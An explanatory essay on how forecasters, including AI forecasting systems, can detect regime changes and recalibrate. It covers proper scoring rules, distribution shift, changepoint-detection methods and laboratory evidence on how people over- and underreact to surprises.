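# How forecasters and AI systems should recalibrate after a regime-change year

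## What calibration is and how a regime change breaks it

A probabilistic forecast expresses uncertainty as a number, such as a 30% chance of rain or a range that should contain next year's inflation nine times in ten. Forecasts are well calibrated when these numbers match how often the events happen, and forecasters earn trust by showing a record of calibration. In May 2021, a panel of 36 private-sector forecasters put a 0.5% chance on US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, exceeding 4% that year. When the economist Jason Furman (2022) reviewed the miss, core inflation was on track for 4.5%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected AI systems to take until the end of 2026 to complete tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time. The systems reached that level in April.

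A miss of that size can be bad luck or a sign of a regime change. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates outcomes, so a forecaster's earlier errors no longer indicate what later errors will be. A regime-change year is one in which such a change causes errors far larger than the earlier record implied.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A forecast is a probability for a yes/no question, and for a quantity it is a probability distribution or, more often in practice, an interval with a stated level such as 90%.

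A forecaster is calibrated on yes/no questions if the events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. If they have said 80% on 200 occasions, about 160 of those events should have happened. If only 120 did, their "80%" has in practice meant 60%. For intervals, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. Out of 100 intervals at the 90% level, about 90 should contain the outcome.

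Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. An inflation interval from 2% to 3% is sharper than one from 0% to 5%, and a probability of 95% is sharper than one of 60%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcomes are known. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call calibration "a joint property of the predictions and the events that materialize". Because calibration also depends on events, a forecaster can lose it without changing any forecasts.

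### Three scores

A score turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, with lower being better. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is

(p − y)²

averaged over questions. Saying 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast therefore gets a penalty of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The Brier and log scores diverge at extreme probabilities. The panel's 0.5% forecast from May 2021 scores 0.99 on the Brier score, whose maximum is 1, and 5.3 on the log score, which has no maximum. Someone who gives an event zero probability and then sees it happen gets an infinite log penalty. This difference matters in practice after a regime change, because events that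 forecasters had almost ruled out begin to occur.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is smallest at p = q. The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that nobody with the same information can remove, and (p − q)² is the price of being wrong about the probability. Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of the linear score, which simply rewards whatever probability the forecaster gave to the outcome. On a yes/no question, someone who believes 80% does best under that rule by announcing 100%.

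For an interval from l to u at level 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

At the 90% level, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. An inflation interval from 1% to 3% receives a penalty of 2 if the outcome falls inside it. If inflation is 3.4%, the penalty is 2 + 20 × 0.4 = 10. An interval from 0% to 5% would have received a penalty of 5 in both cases.

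Coverage and average width are not enough to compare interval forecasts without the interval score. In a simulation, Gneiting and Raftery made 100,000 one-step forecasts of a series whose volatility depends on its current value, using three methods whose 95% intervals all covered very close to 95% of outcomes. Intervals from the true conditional distribution had an average width of 4.00 and an average interval score of 9.55. A single fixed interval, taken from the long-run distribution, had a width of 5.45 and scored 16.09. The third method, which minimises average width for the given coverage, had the narrowest intervals, averaging 3.79, but a worse score than the true distribution, at 10.64. It gets its narrow average by shrinking the interval to a single point when the series is most volatile.

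### As sharp as possible, subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because forecasters can easily fake sharpness by quoting extreme probabilities. But calibration alone is a very low standard, because a forecaster can meet it by always quoting the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in some set of past cases.

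Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed colleague says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest. If it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second, the colleague is also calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. The colleague's forecasts help people decide which days to carry an umbrella, while a constant 30% does not. For calibrated forecasters, the expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), so they can improve it only by moving probabilities toward 0 and 1. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the general result that, among forecasts calibrated in this conditional sense, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising sharpness.

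The same holds for quantities. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that varies from one occasion to the next. The ideal forecaster knows the current mean, while the "climatological" forecaster (the meteorologists' name for someone who quotes the long-run distribution) ignores it.

| | Ideal | Climatological |
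|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Average log score | 1.41 | 1.75 |

Forecasters cannot distinguish the two with a coverage check. This matters to anyone considering retreating to the base rate after a bad year. Doing so always gives up sharpness, and it restores calibration only if the base rate has not changed.

### What can change

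Write x for what the forecaster knows about a case and y for its outcome. The joint probability of the two splits up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit or calibrate a model and the data it is now applied to. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the definitions used below. For example, a bank might estimate each borrower's chance of default.

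In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. At the bank, the mix of applicants changes. This would do no harm if the bank's model gave every kind of applicant exactly the right probability, but real models group together applicants with different risks. Suppose the borrowers rated at 10% are an even mix of people with a 5% risk and people with a 15% risk, so the rating is calibrated. If the mix shifts to one low-risk borrower for every four high-risk ones, 13% of them default, although no individual borrower has become riskier.

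The base rate p(y) can change while p(x | y) stays fixed. Researchers call this label shift or prior probability shift. For example, defaults might triple in a recession while the credit profiles within each group, those who default and those who repay, stay the same as before.

The link itself can also change, so that the same application now carries a different risk. This is concept shift, where p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. When the outcome is a quantity, it helps to separate changes in the average level from changes in the spread. Inflation can settle at a higher average, or keep the same average and vary more widely around it.

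Real changes may not fit these categories. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift too restrictive for common tasks, but also that meaningful prediction on the new data is not feasible without some assumption about the shift. A forecaster who recalibrates after a regime change therefore has to assume, perhaps wrongly, that something has stayed the same.

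### Too narrow or off centre

Suppose that for years before a regime change, a forecaster's errors followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecaster issued 90% intervals that reached 1.645 standard deviations either side of the central forecast.

If the true spread doubles, the interval extends only 0.82 new standard deviations on each side of the mean, and coverage falls to 59%. If the spread stays the same but the true mean rises by one standard deviation, the interval runs from 2.645 standard deviations below the new mean to 0.645 above it, and coverage falls to 74%.

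A coverage of 74% would also result if the mean had not moved and the spread had grown by 47%. A forecaster who tracks only the hit rate sees too many misses in both cases and cannot tell which change has occurred. The two changes need different repairs, though. Widening spreads the forecast out without moving its middle, while recentring moves the middle. The table gives a worked example of each, with all lengths in old standard deviations.

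| What changed | Interval used | Coverage | Misses below / above | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ±1.645 | 90% | 5% / 5% | 4.1 |
| Spread doubled | ±1.645 | 59% | 20.5% / 20.5% | 12.5 |
| Spread doubled | widened to ±3.29 | 90% | 5% / 5% | 8.3 |
| Spread doubled | ±1.645, centre moved up by 1 | 53% | 37% / 9% | 15.4 |
| Mean up by 1 | ±1.645 | 74% | 0.4% / 26% | 6.4 |
| Mean up by 1 | widened to ±2.28 | 90% | 0% / 10% | 5.5 |
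| Mean up by 1 | ±1.645, centre moved up by 1 | 90% | 5% / 5% | 4.1 |

Recentring the intervals when only the spread has grown makes the forecasts worse, because the forecaster is adjusting to a large error that was as likely to have gone the other way. Widening the intervals when the mean has moved is a harder mistake to notice, because it brings coverage back to 90%. But the intervals are then 39% wider than necessary, and nearly every miss still falls on the same side.

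The side on which the misses fall distinguishes the two cases. Gneiting and colleagues use a fuller version of this idea, recording the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome landed. If the forecasts are calibrated, all percentiles occur equally often, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram often means that the distributions were too narrow, a hump-shaped one that they were too wide, and a triangular one that they were biased to one side.

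### What carries over

A track record supports a new forecast only if we assume that future errors will resemble past ones, and practitioners seldom state this assumption. Krüger and Plett (2024) do, in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*. They use past errors to build intervals around published point forecasts of GDP growth, drawing on 1,307 German forecasts for the years 1991 to 2022. Their results suggest that in mid-September, an 80% interval should extend about 0.35 percentage points either side of the forecast for the current year's growth, and about 2 points either side for the next year's. They let the distribution of errors depend on how far ahead the forecast looks, but otherwise assume it is constant over time. It is hard to do much better with some three decades of data, and this kind of assumption is usually reasonable when nothing else is known. But it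 fails when the regime changes. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) puts the average error of US central bankers' one-year-ahead core inflation projections at 0.28 percentage points before the pandemic and 1.39 points from mid-2020 to the end of 2023.

Pooling outcomes from before and after a change can hide the break. Nine years at 90% coverage and one year at 59% average out at 87%, which few people would worry about. Errors of opposite kinds can also cancel. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, one artificial forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students, one who aims too high, one who aims too low and one who is too unsure. The combined 90% intervals cover 89.5% of outcomes, and the histogram of percentiles looks flat, even though every forecast is wrong. A forecaster who was too cautious before a change and too confident after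 it could look well calibrated in the same way.

Some of what a forecaster knew can survive, and the ranking of cases by risk is the most useful example. Go back to the bank and suppose that only the base rate of default has moved, from π to π′. Because p(x | y) has not changed, Bayes' rule multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

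If the base rate goes from 10% to 30%, the factor is about 3.9. A borrower whom the bank had rated at 5% now has a 17% risk, one at 20% has a 49% risk, and one at 50% has a 79% risk. The old probabilities are all much too low, but the order of the borrowers hasn't changed, so the bank can keep its model and correct a single number. Similarly, if the average level of a quantity has moved by the same amount everywhere, the old forecasts still put the cases in the right order. If only the spread has grown, the central forecasts need no correction.

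Concept shift gives no such guarantee. Suppose the bank had correctly rated both airline pilots and nurses at 5%, and then air travel collapsed, raising the pilots' risk to 30% while the nurses' stayed the same. A recalibration map, which uses past outcomes to turn stated probabilities into better calibrated ones, receives the same 5% for both groups, so it must return the same corrected number for both. If the groups are equal in size, that number is 17.5%, which is calibrated for the two groups combined but too low for every pilot and too high for every nurse. To do better, the bank has to relearn how its inputs relate to risk.

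## Telling a regime change from bad luck

Each of these repairs assumes that the forecaster knows the regime has changed. In practice a forecaster sees some bad misses and may mistake bad luck for a regime change, or a regime change for bad luck. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give an example of each kind of mistake. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor manufacturers moving to an X-ray-based process, took this for a fundamental shift, and redirected significant resources to a change that never came. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. As a result it lost its dominance of the American market, and the mistake contributed to its bankruptcy.

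### Two urns

Massey and Wu's experiments reduce the problem to two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. The experimenter starts by drawing from the red urn and, before each draw, has a fixed chance of switching permanently to the blue one. Participants see only the balls drawn. The probability that the switch has happened is easy to compute, but people give too little weight to the chance of a switch and the mix of balls in each urn.

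The probability that the regime has changed depends on the balls drawn and on two numbers. The transition probability, q, is the chance per period that the old regime changes to the new one. The diagnosticity, d, is how many times more likely you are to draw a blue ball from the blue urn than from the red one. If the blue urn is 60% blue and the red urn is 40% blue, d is 1.5. If they are 90% and 10% blue, d is 9. The red urn has the same proportions with the colors swapped, so you are d times more likely to draw a red ball from the red urn than from the blue one.

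Let o be the current odds that the switch has happened, meaning the probability that it has divided by the probability that it hasn't. Before the next draw, a share q of the "not yet" probability moves across, which turns the odds into (o + q)/(1 − q). Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by d for a blue ball or divides them by d for a red one. After a blue ball, therefore,

new odds = d × (o + q)/(1 − q)

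Starting from o = 0 and applying this t times gives a sum over every date j at which the switch could have happened:

odds after t draws = Σⱼ [q(1 − q)ʲ⁻¹ / (1 − q)ᵗ] × d^(blue minus red balls from draw j onwards)

Suppose the first two balls are both blue. With d = 1.5 and q = 0.05, the odds are 0.079 after one ball and 0.204 after two, a probability of 17%. With d = 9 and q = 0.20, they are 2.25 and then 27.6, or 96.5%. (Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, print 0.92 for this case, which is the answer for a transition probability of 0.10.)

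| Probability of a switch after two blue balls | q = 0.05 | q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1.5 | 16.9% | 51.9% |
| d = 9 | 83.2% | 96.5% |

So the same two surprises can mean that a change is unlikely or that it is almost certain. To tell which, a forecaster needs some idea of how often such regimes end and how often the old regime produces such surprises. Massey and Wu point out that outside the laboratory these numbers are often unknown and may be unknowable. But anyone who reacts to a surprise is implicitly assuming values for them.

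### A poor run of twenty forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has made 20 forecasts at 90%, and 15 came true. If the forecaster is still calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the chance of 15 or fewer hits is 4.3%. Because this figure assumes that nothing has changed, subtracting it from 100% does not give the probability that something has changed, given the record.

To answer it we need an alternative. Suppose that a regime change, if there was one, came before the first of the 20 forecasts and lowered the true hit rate to 70%. Each miss is then three times likelier under the new regime (30% against 10%), while each hit is only 0.78 times as likely (70% against 90%). Five misses and fifteen hits multiply the odds by

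3⁵ × 0.778¹⁵ ≈ 5.6

If the forecaster gave such a change a 10% chance beforehand, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5.6:9, which is a probability of 38%. A prior of 2% would rise to 10%, and a prior of 25% to 65%. The record is a good reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to conclude that the regime changed unless the forecaster already half expected it.

The evidence is this weak because exactly 15 hits is not very likely under a 70% hit rate either. The probability is 18%, compared with 3% for a calibrated forecaster. Choosing a different alternative doesn't help much. A 75% hit rate fits the record best, but it makes the record only 6.3 times as likely as a 90% hit rate does. The record is about twice as likely if the hit rate stayed at 90% as it is if the rate fell to 50%.

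### Shared causes

This calculation treats the 20 outcomes as independent, but the outcomes of forecasting questions rarely are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system asked in September 2024 about political and economic events in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election that November. A forecaster who assumed one winner would score very well or very badly on a large set of questions because of that one guess. Some events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affect nearly every question of practical interest.

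If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n outcomes carry as much information about the average hit rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 outcomes with a correlation of 0.2, that is 20/4.8, or about 4. Few people would announce a regime change on the basis of four forecasts.

Correlation between outcomes makes the evidence in the example much weaker. The beta-binomial model, a standard way to model correlated outcomes, lets the hit rate vary from one batch of questions to the next. With an average hit rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.2, the chance of 15 or fewer hits rises from 4% to about 16%. The evidence for an average of 70% falls from 5.6:1 to about 2:1, so its probability rises from the 10% prior to only 18%.

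More questions about the same period therefore add little information. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, and moving both the forecast dates and the resolution dates, so that any one election affects only one period.

Asking more forecasters has the same weakness if they make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. A bad miss by all three models is therefore not much stronger evidence of a regime change than a bad miss by one.

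### Run lengths

The urn problem has only one possible change, between two known regimes. A real forecaster doesn't know what the new regime looks like, and it may not be the last. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, handle both difficulties by tracking the run length, which is the time since the most recent change. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates the whole set with each observation:

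1. For each run length, compute how probable the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
2. Multiply each run's probability by this number and by 1 − H, and move it to a run length one longer. H is the hazard, their term for the transition probability. In general it can depend on how long the run has lasted.
3. Multiply each run's probability by the same number and by H instead, add the results together, and assign the total to run length zero. This is the probability that the next observation will begin a new regime.
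4. Divide everything by the overall total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.
5. Add the new observation to each run's data, and start an empty run that has only the prior.
6. Forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster's yearly errors have long followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hazard, or chance that a new regime begins in a given year, is 5%, so before year 1 there is a 95% chance that the old regime will continue through that year. A new regime would have the same standard deviation but a different mean, for which the forecaster's prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The error in year 1 is 2.5.

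| | Before year 1 | After an error of 2.5 in year 1 | After another 2.5 in year 2 | After an error of 0 in year 2 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old run continues | 95% | 74% | 16% | 88% |
| New run began in year 1 | 5% | 21% | 73% | 5% |
| New run began in year 2 | – | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| New run begins in year 3 | – | – | 5% | 5% |

After one large error, the algorithm still rates bad luck as more likely than a regime change, and its average forecast of next year's error rises only from 0 to 0.46. A second error of the same size makes a regime change the more likely explanation and raises the forecast to 1.86. If year 2 is normal instead, most of the increase in the probability of a regime change disappears. I think a sensible person would want to respond in roughly the same way, but the algorithm has the advantage of making the numbers explicit.

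The last entry in each column is always 5%. With a constant hazard, the probability of run length zero equals the hazard no matter how surprising the latest observation was, because that observation belongs to the run that is ending. This number therefore can't signal a change. Evidence of a change appears over the following observations, as probability builds up on short run lengths.

The prior for the new regime also matters. If its standard deviation had been 10 rather than 3, the first error would have raised the probability of a new run to only 10%. A wider prior spreads its probability over more outcomes, which here leaves less for the one that occurred and makes the error weaker evidence of a new run.

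Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on three real series. In measurements taken while drilling a well, the run length dropped when the average changed abruptly between layers of rock. The stated uncertainty grew after each change because the new run had little data. For daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, they held the mean at zero and let only the variance change. For British coal mine disasters, they let the accident rate change. A forecaster can therefore use the same procedure to look for a shift in the centre, the spread or the base rate, but must specify which.

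### Coverage errors over blocks of time

Some forecasters would rather not model the new regime at all. If they issue intervals at a stated level, they can check whether coverage has drifted away from that level. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, build a test of this kind. For 90% intervals, score each outcome +0.1 if it falls inside and −0.9 if it falls outside. While coverage stays at 90%, these scores average zero. Then for a block running from some start date to the present, compute

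|sum of the scores| / √(number of outcomes in the block)

Dividing by the square root of the number of errors puts long and short blocks on a similar scale, because the typical size of the sum of n independent chance errors grows like √n. The test repeats this calculation for every start date in the current window and signals a change if any block's result exceeds a threshold.

The test has to try many start dates because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 90% intervals cover all of the first 100 outcomes and only 80% of the next 100. The scores sum to +10 and then −10, so a block of all 200 outcomes gives zero, while a block that starts at outcome 101 gives 10/√100 = 1. A pooled track record can look well calibrated for the same reason.

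When the test signals a change, the full procedure keeps the existing interval width for a round of three outcomes, then re-estimates it from data collected since the signal, in rounds that triple in length. In simulated streams of 10,000 outcomes, Liang and colleagues found that its cumulative coverage error was comparable to that of adaptive conformal inference (a rule that widens intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit) with the best setting chosen in hindsight.

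These simulations used a threshold of 4, which is extremely cautious for anyone with a short record. The forecaster with 15 hits out of 20 scores 0.67, and it would take 20 misses in a row to reach 4. If coverage fell to 59%, as it does when the spread doubles, reaching the threshold would take about 170 outcomes. The thresholds in the paper's mathematical guarantee start at about 28, and even if every forecast missed, exceeding that would take nearly 1,000 outcomes.

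The design suits a system that receives thousands of outcomes. An economist with a few dozen could use the same statistic with a much lower threshold. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the statistic for any single block has a standard deviation of 0.3 from chance alone, so 0.67 is a little over two standard deviations. But a lower threshold causes more false alarms, particularly when the test scans many blocks.

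### False alarms and delay

Every detection method trades faster detection against more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with CUSUM, a classic procedure from quality control. CUSUM adds up the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio (how much more likely the observation is after the change than before), resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. In the paper's example, the mean of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner, but it also produces a false alarm at observation 112.

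There is a limit to how good this trade can be. If a method raises false alarms at an average rate of α per observation, then for small α its average delay, taken at the least favourable date for the change, is at least about

|log α| / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old regimes, which is the average log likelihood ratio that one observation contributes once the change has happened. CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare, so cleverer statistics cannot do much better with the same data. Applying the formula to the kinds of change discussed so far gives these approximate minimum delays, in number of outcomes:

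| Change | What the forecaster records | One false alarm per 100 | One false alarm per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate falls from 90% to 70% | Hits and misses | 30 | 45 |
| Hit rate falls from 90% to 50% | Hits and misses | 9 | 14 |
| Mean rises by one standard deviation | Hits and misses of 90% intervals | 43 | 64 |
| Mean rises by one standard deviation | Size and direction of each error | 9 | 14 |

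A forecaster who resolves 20 independent questions a year and will accept one false alarm per 1,000 needs more than two years to detect a fall in interval coverage to 70%. Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only about half. The easiest improvement is to record the size and direction of errors, instead of only whether the interval contained the outcome, which cuts the delay by more than three quarters.

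These figures assume that the forecaster plans for continuous monitoring. Many people instead rerun an ordinary significance test until it gives a significant result. Classical calibration tests are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*). Someone who checks every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year, according to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026). In *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring language-model evaluations, a standard rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

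Arnold and colleagues use e-values instead, which work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each outcome multiplies it by a likelihood ratio. In the 20-forecast example, a miss multiplies it by 3 and a hit by 0.78. If the forecaster is still calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. In the example it ends at 5.6, well short of 20. The reciprocal of an e-value serves as a cautious p-value, which here is 18%, compared with 4% from a test planned for exactly 20 forecasts.

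Being able to look at any time seems to make a test only modestly worse at detecting changes. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test of this type raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect changes. In *Who Drifted*, such a test detected between 83% and 100% of the changes while keeping false alarms to 3% or less. I see little case for the ordinary test for anyone who checks a track record more than once.

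### Changes that have not reached the data

All of these methods compare how probable the data are with and without a change. If the change has not yet affected any observed outcome, the two probabilities are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no statistical method can detect the change. Forecasters usually face this problem, because a question about events five years away gives no feedback for five years.

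*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a mental health classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that did not use outcomes did not reliably detect the drop. A detector that used outcomes and fired when precision dropped by more than 5% caught the decline soon after it began if outcomes arrived immediately, but lagged by several simulation steps if they arrived a week late. With a delay of a month or a year, it never fired within the 20 steps, which covered about 34 days. The year's delay is arguably the most realistic case.

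The absence of an alarm is then very weak evidence of stability. In the urn formula, the probability that the regime has changed keeps rising while no signals arrive. After t periods it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ, so with a transition probability q of 5% a year, a forecaster who has waited five years for the first outcome should put 23% on the old regime having ended. Knowing the causes of a change can raise that figure sooner. The bank that lends to airline pilots can see that air travel has collapsed, and it should change its estimate without waiting for defaults.

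## How people revise their beliefs after a surprise

In laboratory experiments, people revise their forecasts too much after a surprise in some settings and too little in others, and the setting predicts fairly well which error they make. Experimenters can measure both errors because they control the process that generates the outcomes and can compute the correct revision.

### System neglect

Massey and Wu ran three experiments with their two urns. In the first, 40 participants at the University of Chicago each watched 18 sequences of ten balls. After every ball they stated the probability that the switch to the blue urn had already happened. The screen always showed the transition probability and the mix of balls in each urn, so participants had everything they needed to apply Bayes' rule.

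Participants took these numbers into account, but not enough. Massey and Wu fitted a version of the Bayesian formula in which people can act as if the numbers differed from those on the screen. Their estimates imply the following values.

| | On the screen | Implied by participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probability | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 3.4%, 5.8%, 7.1%, 10% |
| Diagnosticity | 1.5, 3, 9 | 2.1, 2.8, 5.6 |

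The implied values rise with the true ones, but over a much narrower range. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people react mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. People should therefore be most prone to overreact when regimes rarely end and signals are noisy, and to underreact when regimes end often and signals are clear.

Random mistakes could also create this pattern. If the correct answer is close to 100%, for example, almost any mistake will be an underestimate. To address this, the second experiment, with 32 students, matched sequences so that the correct answer was about the same in every system. Three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% chance of a switch when the diagnosticity is 1.5 and the transition probability is 5%. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also implies a 41% chance when the diagnosticity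 is 4 and the transition probability is 15%. Random mistakes should affect both cases equally, but participants still tended to give higher answers in the stable, noisy systems. For 29 of the 32, most comparisons between systems fit the prediction of system neglect.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. They first did so when the probability of a switch averaged only 11% in the most stable and noisy system, but 90% in the most unstable and precise one.

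System neglect predicts that people will overreact more in some systems than in others, but not whether they will overreact on average. The average reaction differed between the experiments. When participants stated probabilities, their typical response to a blue ball was too small in 11 of the 12 systems. When they predicted colours, they changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability start from their previous answer and adjust it too little, whereas a choice between two colours can't be adjusted slightly.

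In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) found that people given the same signals underreacted when judging the hidden state and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. So a forecaster might be too slow to say that the regime has changed and still move next year's forecast too far.

### Forecasts of quantities

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, tested system neglect with forecasts of demand. In their experiment, temporary shocks affect demand for a single period, while permanent shocks shift its underlying level. A forecaster should correct each forecast by some fraction of the latest error:

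new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

If n is the typical size of the temporary shocks and c that of the permanent ones, the best fraction depends only on W = c²/n²:

α* = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

The best α is zero when there are no permanent shocks, because every error is noise around a fixed level, and 0.94 when permanent shocks are four times as large as temporary ones. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, repeated these two conditions, out of the original six, with 274 students at two universities.

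| Permanent shocks (c) | Temporary shocks (n) | Best α | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The original participants' 0.39 would have been right if permanent shocks were half as large as temporary ones, and their 0.70 would have been right if permanent shocks were about 1.3 times as large. The true ratios were 0 and 4, respectively. As with the urns, people treated the two environments as much more alike than they were.

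Kremer and colleagues found that these biases reduce forecast accuracy more in stable environments. By the formula for this kind of forecasting rule, using an α of 0.39 when the level never moves raises the expected squared error by 24%. Using an α of 0.70 when the best value is 0.94 raises it by only 7%, because the forecast still corrects most of its error each period.

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, studied processes with no regime changes. They recruited 207 people online, showed them 40 past values of a series and asked for forecasts over the next 40 rounds. Each value equalled a fixed share of the previous value plus a random shock. The researchers used the forecasts to estimate the share that participants appeared to expect.

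| True share carried over | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share implied by the forecasts | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

People overreacted most when shocks disappeared immediately, and hardly at all when they lasted forever. They also overreacted more when forecasting further ahead. Technical knowledge didn't help much. Computer science and engineering students at MIT made the same errors whether or not the researchers told them what type of equation generated the data.

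Afrouzi and colleagues attribute the overreaction to people relying too much on the latest value when they estimate the long-run average, because that value comes to mind easily. Their evidence is that overreaction fell when the screen showed a line at the true average, and when participants had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. Forecasters could easily do something like the second by looking through older data before they revise.

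### Practice

Participants in the original urn experiments faced a new system in every sequence, which gave them little chance to learn. Li and colleagues therefore assigned each of 240 students to one of the 12 systems for 20 sequences, and told them after each sequence when the switch had happened.

System neglect weakened only slightly. In the last four sequences, 40 of the 48 comparisons between systems still went in the predicted direction. Participants earned an average of $11.05, compared with $12.95 for a perfect Bayesian and $8.00 for someone who always answered 50%. Earnings rose over the session for 131 of the 240 participants (55%), which is not distinguishable from chance. Participants learned mostly where signals were very clear.

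Li and colleagues give a plausible explanation for this. They describe each participant by two numbers: how far a blue ball raises the stated probability, and how far a red ball changes it. For each sequence, they found the pair of numbers that would have earned the most, then tried that pair on the other sequences from the same system. In one clear and stable system, the best pair for one sequence earned between $0.48 and $0.80 on the others. In a noisier and less stable system, the results for the best pair from another sequence ranged from a loss of $0.64 to a gain of $0.77. Someone who learns a lesson from a single regime change may therefore do worse in the next one. Outside the laboratory, forecasters see few regime changes and often wait years for feedback, so they probably learn even less from experience.

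### Weak and strong signals

People make similar errors when no regime change is possible. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. For the simplest version of the task, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

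where strength is the logarithm of the odds that a single card should produce, starting from even odds. A card that should move someone from 50% to 90% moves them to about 83% under this formula. The formula roughly doubles the strength of very weak signals. The switch from overreaction to underreaction comes at a signal that should move someone to 64%, which corresponds to a diagnosticity of 1.8. Massey and Wu's estimates also put the switch between 1.5 and 3. Many earlier experiments had found that people mostly underreact, but they had rarely used signals weak enough to show the opposite.

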